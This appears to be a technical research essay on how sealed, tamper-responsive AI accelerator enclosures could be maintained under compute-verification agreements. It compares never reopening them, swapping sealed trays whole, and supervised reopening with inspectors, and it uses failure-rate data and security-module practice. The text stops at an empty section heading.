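Project Natick, Microsoft's experiment with underwater data centres, tested what happens to servers when nobody can reach them. The team lowered a steel vessel to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in June 2018 and raised it in July 2020. According to Microsoft, the vessel contained 864 standard servers in 12 racks, used 240 kilowatts, and held dry nitrogen instead of air. The plan allowed for up to five years without maintenance. When a server failed, the operators took it offline.

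*Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, an article in the trade publication DCD, reports that six of 855 submerged servers failed in just over 25 months, while eight of 135 failed in a comparison group on land. (Sources differ slightly on the number of submerged servers.) The annual failure rates were 0.33% underwater and 2.8% on land. The rate on land was roughly eight times as high, but with so few failures the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 24.

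Microsoft suspected that the servers lasted longer because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to jostle the components. If the second explanation is right, repairs cause some failures, and a sealed enclosure would prevent them.

The result may not carry over to AI hardware. Natick's racks used an average of 20 kilowatts each, while the accelerators alone in one NVL72 can give off 86 kilowatts. Nitrogen and the absence of technicians would not obviously prevent memory errors, the main weakness of Delta's H100s. They would more plausibly prevent loose and corroded connectors. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who heads its cloud operations, told DCD that it had worked but that she was not building underwater data centres anywhere.

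Hyrax, which Lyu and colleagues built for Azure, applies fail-in-place to ordinary cloud servers. When a memory module, drive or fan fails, Hyrax switches off that part, tests the server and returns it to service with slightly less capacity. It allows at most two failed parts of each type per server. The team ran it on some Azure clusters for a few months, then simulated six years of operation on 66 clusters using real failure records. Hyrax reduced repairs by 50–60% while the clusters offered customers the same capacity.

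Part of the benefit came from speed, since switching off a broken part takes hours. Half of Azure's ordinary repairs took three days or longer, and the slowest 1% took at least 190 days, partly because of shortages of spare parts. At any time, 2% of servers were waiting for repair.

However, Lyu and colleagues concluded that Hyrax could not eliminate repairs. A server has only one motherboard and usually only one network card, and if either fails the whole server is out of use. They found that over 6 to 10 years without repairs, the lost capacity would cost more than most new data centre designs could save. Going four years without repairs would be easier, since fewer parts would fail. But broken parts are harder to leave in place in AI servers than in the servers they studied. A customer who rents a small part of an ordinary server may not notice a missing memory module, but a training job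 needs every accelerator it was assigned.

Data centres in orbit would face the same problem. Google has announced a plan to put TPUs on satellites, and SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data centre satellites. Hively (2026) reported in August that SpaceX will use Nvidia GPUs for its Starmind project (*SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*). Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, estimate that operators would need perhaps 38% more solar panels, racks, cooling and other supporting hardware over five years because they could not swap failed chips. Losing 9% of the remaining chips each year for five years also comes to about 38%, so the estimate may assume a replacement rate at the top of the range for ordinary clusters.

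*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a one-megawatt orbital cluster of ten 100-kilowatt nodes with one more in reserve. Under Turyshev's assumptions, parts that fail or wear out would require about 70 interventions a year, or seven per active node. The count covers the whole spacecraft, so it is not a forecast for a rack on the ground. He proposes that robots replace standard modules. He warns that if the original design leaves out maintenance, operators will often have to discard whole nodes, or replaceable parts will be where no robot can reach them.

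His conclusion is evidence against sealing hardware for life, because he reached it for a place where sending a technician is extremely expensive. The satellites may soon provide better evidence. If companies launch thousands of accelerators that nobody can service, their records will show how quickly such a fleet shrinks, although radiation would add failures that do not occur on the ground.

### Parts that stop the whole enclosure

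The calculation for a 72-accelerator rack covers only accelerators, but the rack also depends on pumps, power supplies, switches and cables. Turyshev measures the loss from a fault by multiplying how often it happens, how much capacity it removes and how long that capacity stays unavailable. A typical repair in an Azure data centre takes three days. In an enclosure with a four-year life, a fault at a random moment lasts two years on average, so the loss is about 240 times as large.

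Shared faults add directly to the accelerator failure rate. If a fault stops 1% of racks each year, every accelerator faces an extra 1% annual risk. Turyshev's target for the complete loss of a 100-kilowatt node, about the size of an NVL72, is 1–3% a year. Over four years, that would remove 4–11% of the nodes, including all their healthy accelerators.

IBM's experience with its Vela cluster suggests that even this target may be hard to meet. If permanent faults had caused only one in ten of the cluster's server crashes, they would still have removed 2.4% of servers a year.

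Designers can protect against some of these faults by moving parts outside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to cool a sealed accelerator with liquid. Tubes could carry coolant through the wall, which would let technicians replace pumps outside, but an attacker could try to get in through the holes. Or the coolant could circulate entirely inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. This would give an attacker fewer ways in, but the inner pump would have to last as long as the enclosure or have a backup.

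Power supplies are easy to replace if they sit outside the wall, but an attacker can then interfere with the voltage. A sudden voltage change at the right moment can make a chip accept unauthorised firmware, so an enclosure with external power supplies needs sensors that detect such changes.

Switches and cables are harder to move. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) reports that an NVL72 has more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres. Kohli and Teissier recommend replacing the copper with arrays of small lasers, with spares in each array so that the link survives when individual lasers fail. A switch tray has no such simple backup. When one fails, every accelerator in the rack loses some bandwidth, and in a lockstep training job a slow rack delays all the others.

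The enclosure's own equipment can fail too. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three guarantee processors that vote on each decision. They propose this mainly to catch a compromised processor, but it could also keep the accelerators running when one processor breaks. A battery inside a tamper-responsive enclosure must outlast the accelerators. False alarms that disable accelerators would add to the losses.

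### Accelerators that give wrong results

Some accelerators keep working but occasionally miscalculate. This is called silent data corruption, and it can be hard to trace. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring values in a model with two trillion parameters suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server had stored those values and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

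They did all of this remotely, so a sealed enclosure would not have prevented it. The comparison tests that Meta uses to find such faults also need no physical access, so an operator could run them regularly on a sealed rack.

The operator must still decide how much hardware to switch off. Meta found its seven faulty servers among roughly 4,000 over about 74 days, a rate of 0.9% of servers a year. If tests could identify only the faulty server, the operator would have to switch off all eight of its accelerators, and silent corruption would add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly loss. If tests could identify the single faulty accelerator, silent corruption would add only about 0.1 points.

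Diagnosis therefore matters more when nobody can look inside. Azure's automatic diagnosis was good enough for Hyrax. When it identified a memory module, drive or fan as faulty, it had the right type of part 98.8% of the time. Lyu and colleagues argue that a fail-in-place system can tolerate switching off some healthy parts by mistake, because each is a tiny share of total capacity. This holds for memory modules but much less for accelerators, which account for most of an AI server's value.

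### The cost of idle accelerators

An operator who can never replace anything has to buy extra hardware at the start. If h is the yearly rate of permanent losses from all causes, the average share of accelerators still working over t years is (1 − exp(−ht)) / (ht). With losses of 2% a year for four years, the average is 96.1%, so the operator needs about 4% more hardware to make up for the lost computation.

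Petrie and Aarne's cost thresholds therefore translate into annual loss rates. The 2% threshold for extra hardware allows combined losses of about 1% a year, the 5% threshold for systems required by regulation allows about 2.5%, and the 20% threshold allows about 9.4%. That last rate is slightly above the highest replacement rate for ordinary clusters, but it would also have to cover shared faults.

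These limits are somewhat strict, because operators of ordinary clusters also have to pay for replacements. If 2% of accelerators fail each year, an operator who replaces them all buys 8% more accelerators over four years, unless a warranty covers the cost. The extra cost of never reopening is the power supplies, cooling and network connections that sit idle beside failed accelerators. Parrack and Moorhouse presumably count only this supporting hardware for the same reason.

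Losses also build up gradually, so most of the lost computation falls in the later years, when newer accelerators have made the old ones less valuable. Avoiding repairs saves money too. At Azure, repairs account for 9–12% of the total cost of owning a server, though the share is probably lower for AI servers, which cost far more to buy.

The calculation assumes that the operator can use every working accelerator in every rack. If each rack must keep exactly 64 available, the eight spares add a fixed 12.5% to that number from the first day, whether or not any accelerator fails. The spares could do other work until they are needed, such as answering users' requests, but could not contribute to the main job.

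Large clusters also need spare capacity for temporary faults, whether or not they are sealed. Cui and colleagues estimated from Delta's records that keeping a large job available 99.9% of the time would require 5% more hardware than the job uses, costing more than $1 million a month. The reserve for permanent losses would be additional. The reserve for temporary faults could shrink if software recovered servers faster, without individual repairs. Cui and colleagues calculated that raising each server's availability from about 99.4% to 99.9% would reduce this reserve by a factor of 2.5.

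### A trial that could show whether it works

Operators could test the idea without building an enclosure. The cheapest method is to repeat the Hyrax simulation with the repair records of a large AI cluster, treating the affected part as permanently lost in every repair where a technician touched the hardware. This would show how much capacity would remain after four years and which parts caused most of the losses.

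The next step would be to run some racks under normal training loads and never open them. A comparison group with ordinary repairs would show whether leaving machines alone makes them more reliable, as it may have done in Project Natick. The trial would have to count every lost accelerator, including those a technician could have recovered by reseating a cable.

Never reopening the enclosures would be practical for regulated AI hardware if combined losses stayed below about 2.5% a year. At that rate, 150 racks of 72 accelerators would lose more than 500 accelerators over two years, enough to measure the rate precisely.

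Shared faults are harder to measure because each rack provides only one observation. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of racks a year are lost completely, the operator would need 300 rack-years without a complete loss, or 150 racks running for two years. The racks should come from several production batches, because a trial of one good batch would not measure the risk of getting a bad one.

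## Seal small units and swap them whole

A sealed rack that nobody may open loses capacity with every permanent breakdown. If designers seal smaller units instead, such as single accelerators or trays, the operator can swap a failed unit for another without anyone on site opening either one. Technicians continue to service the cables, drives, power supplies and pumps outside the seal.

Small seals also have a security advantage. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who defeats a large enclosure reaches every accelerator in it, and that a larger surface can have more flaws. A seal around the chip package could be added early in the supply chain, and altering the circuits beneath it would probably require a tool such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires chips at microscopic scale. If a tamper-responsive seal is triggered by mistake, the operator loses one small unit instead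 of a whole rack.

### Current racks already work this way

Technicians who maintain the newest racks rarely replace an individual accelerator on site. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers every serviceable part of one of the company's racks, including drives, power supplies, cable cartridges and the manifold that distributes coolant, but has no procedure for an accelerator or a CPU. The smallest serviceable part that contains them is the compute tray. Nvidia's (2025) service manual for its DGX GB200 rack requires all replacement parts to come from Nvidia and lists only three that customers can obtain and replace themselves: power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives.

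Swapping a tray takes some work. According to Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, a trained technician switches the tray off, unplugs it, takes out its drives and slides it onto a lift. The technician caps the connectors at the back, blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes, and fills the tray with nitrogen. A tag records the technician's name, the date and the pressure, and the tray goes into a bag with a tamper label. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* recommends but does not require checking the new tray's nitrogen pressure against its tag. The technician then pumps in coolant until the bubbles stop, inspects the connectors and slides the tray in.

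None of this obviously requires opening the tray, except perhaps removing the boot drive, so a sealed tray could go through almost the same routine. Technicians could still reseat a tray by sliding it out and back in, but they could not reach a loose connector inside it.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, now in full production, should have fewer such connectors. Nvidia says a circuit board inside the tray replaces the earlier cables, and the network cards have their own modular bays. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports the company's claim that the design makes assembly and service 18 times faster.

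### What can stay outside the seal

A wall around the whole tray is the simplest design, but it would enclose a lot of hardware besides the accelerators. In a GB300 tray, that hardware includes nine drives and a separate network card for storage and management traffic, according to Nvidia's *Node Configurations*. If a drive failed inside the wall, the operator would have to choose between working without it and sending away four good accelerators.

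The enclosure wall may be better placed between the liquid-cooled and air-cooled parts. Lenovo says that its GB300 rack cools the CPUs, accelerators and switch chips with liquid, and the drives, optical modules and power boards with air. A tighter enclosure around only the liquid-cooled parts would leave the others accessible and would not need openings for air. The guarantee processor would have to encrypt anything it wrote to the drives, and because the power supply would be outside, the enclosure would again need voltage sensors.

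It is harder to decide whether network cards belong inside the enclosure. Gupta and colleagues found that technicians at Meta often fix them by reseating, which is a good reason to leave them outside. But one of Petrie and Aarne's proposals for existing accelerators uses the network card itself as the guarantee processor. The card then has to be inside, where each failure could mean swapping a whole tray. With a separate guarantee processor that encrypts the data before it reaches an ordinary network card, the card could stay outside.

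### How many failures fall inside

Salpekar and colleagues' breakdown of interruptions to Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators gives a rough idea of how many faults would fall inside such a seal. HBM, GPU compute, on-chip memory and thermal parts caused about 32% of the interruptions. The "PCIe device" category accounts for another 18%, but it combines accelerators with drives, which could stay outside the seal. If every PCIe fault came from an accelerator, the share inside the seal would be about 50%. Including silent data corruption, which probably comes from an accelerator or a CPU, would raise it to 55%.

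Only about 10% of the interruptions came from parts that clearly belong outside the enclosure, namely drives, network equipment and cooling. Another quarter came from software bugs, host maintenance, kernel faults and reboots, which mostly need no physical work. The rest, mainly communication timeouts between accelerators, could have started inside the enclosure or outside it.

These are shares of interruptions, and shares of repairs may be quite different. A reset clears many memory errors, so HBM probably accounts for a smaller share of repairs than of interruptions. The DGX GB200 has enough power supplies that a technician can replace a failed one without stopping the rack, so a count of interrupted jobs would miss that repair. Both effects suggest that more than half of physical repairs could take place outside a well-placed seal, but nobody has published the repair records that would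 confirm it.

### Three healthy accelerators for every broken one

The main cost of sealing a tray is that one dead accelerator takes three working ones with it. The failure formula for a sealed rack applies here too, with four accelerators instead of 72. At the top of the published range, 9% a year, about 30% of trays would have at least one dead accelerator within a year. For a site with 100,000 accelerators in 25,000 trays, the numbers are:

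| Yearly failure rate per accelerator | Trays with a failure within a year | Trays swapped per day | Healthy accelerators removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 8 |
| 3% | 11% | 8 | 25 |
| 9% | 30% | 25 | 74 |

CPUs, memory modules and anything else inside the wall would add to these figures.

Scrapping every removed tray would quickly become expensive. At an annual failure rate of 2%, an operator would use up 32% more trays over four years, whereas replacing accelerators one at a time would use up 8% more accelerators. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. At those prices, the difference between the two approaches is at most 19% of the hardware bill, just inside Petrie and Aarne's highest cost threshold of 20%. The failure rate would have to be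 about 0.5% for the difference to stay within their 5% threshold for regulated systems.

Scrapping is therefore affordable only if accelerators are very reliable. Alternatively, the manufacturer can open the tray in a workshop, replace the broken part, reseal the tray and return it to stock. This still requires reopening trays, but in a few workshops, which are easier to watch than many data centres.

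Sealing each accelerator separately would help in the workshop, because a technician could replace one without disturbing the seals on the other three. It would help less on site, because technicians cannot remove a single accelerator from a tray in current racks. It would also require a different board. In another of its water-cooled products, Lenovo has technicians replace a GB200 NVL4-type board as a single unit, using special jigs.

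### How operators service hardware security modules

The nearest working example is the hardware security module, a sealed device that stores and uses cryptographic keys. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual for its 4769 card that if anything triggers a tamper sensor, even by accident, the card erases its device key and never works again. The owner can change the batteries as long as the card never loses power. For any other fault in the sealed module, the practical remedy is to replace the card.

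Entrust's network modules respond less drastically to tampering. According to Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM*, a tamper event resets the module to its factory state. If an inspection finds no sign of tampering, administrators can restore the keys with enough of their smart cards. An AI enclosure could use a similar rule after a false alarm, although a state trying to break a treaty might control all the cards unless the verifier held some of them.

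Where a designer puts a fan can decide whether replacing it is routine or triggers a tamper response. Fans and power supplies sit outside Entrust's security boundary, so technicians can replace them without a tamper event. On some models, however, the fan tray also holds the batteries for the tamper sensors, and Entrust's *HSM maintenance* gives technicians 30 minutes to fit a new tray before the module treats its absence as tampering. The other Entrust guide allows an hour if the mains power is off, and unlimited time in standby. Thales' *Power Supply and Fan Maintenance*, for a comparable module, lets technicians change a power supply freely but warns that opening the fan bay causes a tamper event.

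Owners who cannot tolerate an outage run several modules as a group. When one fails, the others take over its work, as Thales' *Adding, Removing, Replacing, or Reconnecting HA Group Members* explains. An administrator deletes the failed module from the list of trusted devices, creates a new certificate on the replacement, registers it, and adds its serial number to the group. If the failed module was the group's primary member, the administrator must delete and rebuild the group.

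AI cluster operators can copy most of this. Accelerators are easier to replace in one respect, because the job can restart from a checkpoint and the replacement does not need the old unit's secret keys. But security modules are small and rarely need replacing, while a large AI site might replace several trays a day.

### Admitting a replacement unit

A new tray has no history at the site, so the verifier needs evidence of its identity before trusting its records. IBM's card leaves the factory with a certified device key, which it uses to sign test messages that prove it is genuine. A manufacturer could install a similar key in an accelerator before sealing the enclosure, then enter the matching public key and the unit's identity in a table. This would complete the digital part of the unit's enrolment. For international agreements, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production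 publish its own table, so that outsiders can check whether the tables agree.

When the tray arrives, somebody checks the seal, and a technician installs the tray and switches it on. The verifier's software sends it a fresh random number. The tray signs the number together with a record of its firmware, and the software checks this attestation against the table.

The key has to be inside the seal with the accelerator. The service manual for Nvidia's older DGX H100 server explains how to replace the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can hold a computer's identity keys. If a sealed tray kept its identity in a removable part like this, anyone could move the identity to another tray by moving the part.

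The operator then declares which devices will communicate in the cluster, replacing the old tray's identity with the new one's. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each guarantee processor reads the declaration and looks up the public keys of the devices it will send data to. It generates a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it out. The receivers decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows. The protocol uses slow public-key cryptography only at the start, so the links can run at full speed afterwards.

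Whenever a tray is removed, its neighbours should generate new session keys, because deleting the old tray's name is not enough. Each device encrypts everything it sends with one session key, which all its receivers share. The removed tray may therefore still hold its former neighbours' keys, and Petrie and Aarne warn that somebody who compromised one device could use such keys to read the neighbours' transmissions or forge new ones. Erasing the keys from the old tray would help, but a broken tray may not respond to the command.

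How quickly the old tray's identity stops working depends on how devices look up public keys. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which each guarantee processor asks an external governance system for permission and keys. Deleting the old tray's entry there blocks it from every new cluster, but an outage would delay admitting replacements. In their decentralised version, each device keeps its own copy of the key table. This works without a central service, but a device with an outdated copy could still accept the old tray.

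### Links, coolant and spare parts

The links between sealed units are exposed. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering superlab* describes the copper spine that joins 18 compute trays and nine switch trays in a Vera Rubin rack. That spine would lie entirely outside the trays' seals. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this kind of traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power if the chip did the work itself, or less with dedicated hardware. Encrypting HBM traffic would take about 11%, but that traffic never leaves the accelerator package.

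Nvidia has since built much of this in. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the new rack encrypts every connection, including NVLink. This largely answers the objection for a verifier who trusts Nvidia's chips and keys. A rival government might not trust them, and would then want an independently auditable guarantee processor to control the encryption.

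Switch trays may also need sealing. They suit whole-unit swaps because technicians remove them in one piece, as Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* describes. Nvidia states that a Vera Rubin rack can keep running while a technician replaces a switch tray. Its next design, the Kyber rack, may be less convenient. Lockwood's notes on a display model describe trays that still hold four accelerators, but with the cables and switches combined in one very large switch tray. A single fault there could require replacing a much bigger sealed unit.

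The cables also make faults harder to diagnose. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the copper backplane of the GB200 NVL72 was still unreliable after long testing, and that the tools for finding its faults were poor. An operator who cannot tell a bad cable from a bad tray will send away healthy trays. Moving the suspect tray to another slot, to see whether the fault follows it, would settle many cases without breaking a seal.

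Each swap requires disconnecting the coolant lines that pass through the enclosure wall. IBM's sealed card draws about 23 watts at most, so air flowing over its surface can cool it, but an accelerator can give off about 50 times as much heat. A tamper-responsive tray would have to tolerate technicians draining it, blowing air through it and filling it with nitrogen while its sensors stay on. The coolant runs in its own tubes, so opening a coupling doesn't have to expose the electronics.

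The operator also needs sealed spares on site. If accelerators fail at 3% a year and a replacement tray takes 30 days to arrive, the site with 25,000 trays would need about 285 spares to be 99% sure of not running out. At no more than $170,000 per tray, the spares would cost less than $50 million, about 1% of the price of the racks. A site with only 250 trays would need seven spares, equal to nearly 3% of its trays, so small operators would do better to share a pool of spares.

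Spares do not keep indefinitely. Tamper sensors need battery power in storage, and Entrust guarantees its batteries for at least three years. Lenovo notes that the nitrogen pressure in a tray also falls over time. Operators would have to rotate and occasionally test their stock, and replace batteries without triggering a tamper response.

The manufacturer would take on most of the remaining work. It would have to seal and enrol every tray, refurbish those that come back, and keep making spares for models it no longer sells. Operators of Nvidia's racks already depend on Nvidia for replacement parts, but under a treaty the manufacturer's government could block exports to a rival state, whose sealed clusters would then shrink with every failure. The parties could reduce that risk by placing a stock of enrolled spares in each country before the treaty takes effect. At a 3% failure rate, a four-year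 stock would need nearly half as many trays as the cluster contains if failed trays were not refurbished.

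## Reopen under supervision: who may open the enclosure and how

An operator who seals trays and swaps them whole still needs somebody to open the failed ones, and an operator with sealed racks may have to open them on site. Under supervised reopening, the operator reports a fault, the operator and the verifier both attend a planned repair, and they keep a joint record of what changed. An open enclosure without such a record is as clear a violation as it would be under a total ban on opening.

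This approach avoids the main drawbacks of the first two. A rack does not need eight spare accelerators from the first day, and three healthy accelerators do not have to leave the site with each broken one. Shared faults can also be repaired, so a failed pump that would permanently disable a sealed rack can be fixed in a few hours. The drawbacks are the inspectors' time, the delay before they arrive, and the risk that somebody uses the opening to tamper with the hardware or spy on it.

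*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes two kinds of inspection that a repair regime could copy. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors are always present at a data centre to catch violations such as hardware tampering. Under the alternative, inspectors make a limited number of highly structured visits to count and verify specific hardware, and the paper cites a precedent for this in an existing treaty. Neither model fits repairs neatly, because a large site replacing one to 25 accelerators a day would have too many openings for a small quota of visits and possibly too few to keep resident inspectors busy.

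### Monitoring the doors and the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. Part of their proposal for data centres follows START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union. A perimeter surrounds the site, and everything that enters or leaves goes through portals that both sides monitor. They think the fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough if both sides could use them, and that such a system could be ready within two years.

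The portals are meant to stop people from stealing chips, but they would also help with repairs by making it hard to bring in an accelerator that the verifier had not approved. They would be less useful against small items, because a large site receives a steady supply of drives, power supplies and cables, and somebody could hide a tiny implant among them. Portals also can't show what a technician does at an open machine.

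Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors install their own cameras and point them at the chips, to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies one. Inspectors would also count the chips by their unique identifiers. Ordinary serial numbers are not enough, because a determined state could fake them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses tamper-evident seals and cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. One AI site with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 sealed servers would need more than half that number of seals. If 3% of its accelerators failed each year, technicians would break about 3,000 seals a year. The IAEA's experience is therefore better evidence that inspectors can manage many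 seals than that they can replace them this often.

### Who opens the enclosure

Five groups could do the work, and each would bring different risks.

| Who opens it | What they could exploit | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's technicians | Could install an implant or swap a part during the repair | Almost nothing new |
| Manufacturer's technicians | Could add a backdoor for their government, or do a favour for a customer | Cluster layout and failure rates |
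| Accredited third party | Could take bribes from either side | Layout, failure rates and server design |
| Verifier's inspectors | Could spy on or sabotage the cluster | The same, plus any data left in the server |
| Joint team | Little, unless its members collude | Each side sees what the other does |

The operator's technicians are the quickest choice and know the machines best, but they work for the party that the enclosure is meant to constrain. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions data centre maintenance staff among the people who could report violations, and suggests that employees regularly meet the verifier in person, so that a state finds it harder to silence them. Joint repairs would create that contact during ordinary work.

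Manufacturers already repair many servers and know what the inside should look like, but a verifier may not trust the company that designed the chips, especially if the United States and China are checking each other. Commercial loyalty is also a problem. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an on-site inspection. They recommend that companies provide, in advance, the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and that inspectors check these on arrival. For repairs, the operator would need to check the verifier's people in the same way.

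An accredited third party would suit domestic regulation, where a government can license auditors and punish dishonest ones. Rival states would find it harder to agree on a body they all trust. But witnessing a repair requires less trust than inspecting an AI programme, because the operator can erase the server first, so the witness sees only hardware. States might accept some third parties as repair witnesses that they would not allow to examine their models.

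A joint team protects best against a single dishonest member. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose this arrangement for the factories that would make guarantee processors. Cameras would run continuously, and one person from each major bloc could be on site at any time. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. In a data centre, the operator's technician could do the repair while an inspector from the other bloc watched and handled the seals. The inspector would then not touch the operator's hardware, which would avoid arguments over who broke a working accelerator.

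Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that both would want the enclosures to be hard to defeat. Because a bloc might hide a flaw in the enclosures it supplied, they propose denying it the access to the chips it would need to exploit the flaw. That conflicts with joint repairs, where a witness from the supplying bloc would stand next to the open server. Under this scheme, the witness should come from a third country or watch by camera from another room.

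### When the inspector is the threat

Operators have good reason to worry about inspectors. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that operators need assurance that inspectors are not a threat. They point to a practice from decades of nuclear arms control, in which the inspected party's representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

An escort can stop an inspector from wandering off or touching the wrong machine, but is less able to stop the inspector from seeing the number of racks, the cooling and the network layout on the way. If the operator designs its own accelerators, the inside of a server may be a trade secret too. The inspector's equipment could also contain a hidden recorder or transmitter.

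Baker and colleagues describe safeguards for monitoring devices that the verifier would attach to a cluster. Both sides would agree on one simple, open design, the operator would scan the devices for anything added, and physical limits would restrict what they could transmit. The same rules could apply to an inspector's camera and seal reader, which could stay on site between visits. At small computing centres that both sides secure together, Baker and colleagues would also have the operator's guards check that nobody leaves with a storage device.

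*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that operators unwilling to let inspectors into the data hall could send selected chips to a neutral site for inspection, since the chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove. The operator would first take out sensitive parts such as storage drives. For repairs, the neutral site could be a workshop at the edge of the campus, where the operator's staff would bring the sealed server and both sides would open it together. This doesn't work for an enclosure the size of a rack or a hall.

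Some sites may be too sensitive even for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give foreign inspectors less physical access to those sites, and Scher and Thiergart would rather keep AI data centres out of military installations.

The verifier could also do damage by delaying repairs. If an operator needs a rival state's permission for each repair, that state can shrink the operator's working cluster by responding slowly or not turning up. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with chips that need regular licences to keep running, and suggest that the verifier could see each licence without being able to refuse it.

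A repair agreement could apply the same principle by setting a deadline. If the inspector has not come within, say, three days, the operator may open the enclosure in front of the cameras, and the server's certificates stop counting until the verifier has examined the server. The operator loses some proof of compliance but keeps the hardware. This is simple with a tamper-evident enclosure, but with a tamper-responsive one, somebody has to authorise the opening. If that requires the verifier's signature, the verifier can block the opening whatever the agreement says.

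### One supervised opening, step by step

Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a sealed server keeps having uncorrectable memory errors, and resets and remote tests have not helped. No published procedure for AI hardware covers this case, so the sequence below combines elements proposed for other purposes.

First, the operator sends the verifier a fault report. The report names the server and the suspected accelerator, includes the error logs, and lists every part the technician expects to touch. The guarantee processor can sign its own copy of the errors so the operator cannot invent them.

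The verifier then confirms the fault independently, because otherwise the operator could open any server by claiming that it was broken. For example, the guarantee processor can run a memory test and sign the result. A real fault does not prove good faith, since somebody could cause one by overheating the server or disturbing its power. Repair history helps only a little in detecting deliberate faults. With 3% of accelerators failing each year, about 24 of the site's 12,500 servers would need three or more accelerators replaced in a single year by chance. Such a record justifies a closer look but does not prove tampering.

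The next step is notice, in which the two sides agree on a time and exchange the names of those attending. If the verifier picks its witness at random from a pool shortly before the visit, the operator has little time to bribe or pressure that person. The operator uses the notice period to move work off the server and screen neighbouring equipment from view.

Before anyone touches the enclosure, the server exports its signed records of past use and then erases its secrets, including the model data, the keys for its encrypted links and the key that signs certificates. This keeps a dishonest technician from forging certificates with that key and a dishonest inspector from stealing the model. Cutting the power also clears HBM, though not instantly. If the guarantee processor is too damaged to confirm the erasure, the verifier has to treat the processor's key as stolen and remove it from the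 list of trusted devices.

With a tamper-responsive enclosure, both sides also sign a command that suspends the tamper response for this one server for a few hours, and the maintenance window starts then. Petrie and Aarne already require that enough pre-specified stakeholders approve any update to a device's rules, and the same mechanism could check the two signatures.

Two cameras, one controlled by each side, record the opening. The inspector compares the seal with the photographs taken at enrolment, and the technician then breaks it. The inspector looks inside for extra wires, missing sensors or unfamiliar parts. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the thoroughness of such an inspection has limits. Looking at a chip package does not reveal what is inside it. A more realistic aim is to show that nothing changed during the opening except the part named in the fault report.

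The inspector picks the replacement accelerator at random from a stock of spares that both sides have checked and locked away. Aarne and Petrie similarly propose sending new devices to customers in random assortments, so that nobody could steer a compromised batch to a particular buyer. The inspector checks that the number printed on the replacement matches the number it reports electronically. The old accelerator stays in a sealed bag in a locked store until the two sides agree what to do with it.

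The technician should run the acceptance test before the server is closed, so that a failed repair doesn't require breaking a new seal. The inspector then applies and photographs a fresh seal, and the tamper sensors restart. The server generates new keys, and the verifier enrols it again. Both sides sign a record of the serial numbers and any discrepancies, with explanations, similar to the final report Avellar and Grunewald propose for export inspections.

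Aarne and Petrie would have devices log when they are switched on and off, so that an owner has to explain every gap to inspectors. If a supervised repair caused the gap, the repair record already contains the explanation.

With an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours, the maintenance window would probably last about half a working day. The other seven accelerators are idle throughout.

### If a camera fails or the operator cannot wait

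A supervised repair depends on an unbroken record that nobody has changed or swapped an item, which nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Small accidents can break that record, such as a camera that stops recording or an inspector who leaves the room. Some repairs cannot wait for an inspector. If coolant is leaking onto live electronics, the operator should be allowed to break the seal immediately, as long as they report it and leave the cameras running. The verifier would then treat the server as unverified.

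Trust is difficult to restore after a gap in the record. An inspector who loses track of a container of uranium can weigh and measure its contents again, but no quick measurement can show that nobody has altered an accelerator. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging a random sample of newly made devices in great detail to compare them with their design, but they expect thorough imaging to be so expensive that it might cover only some of the sample. It may be cheaper for the operator to install a verified replacement and send the doubtful server away for examination.

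Avoiding gaps is cheaper still. If one camera failed during 1% of 3,000 openings a year, the verifier would have 30 doubtful servers a year to deal with. Two cameras that failed independently at that rate would leave one doubtful server about every three years. The cameras would need separate power supplies and storage, or one fault could stop both.

### The cost of waiting for an inspector

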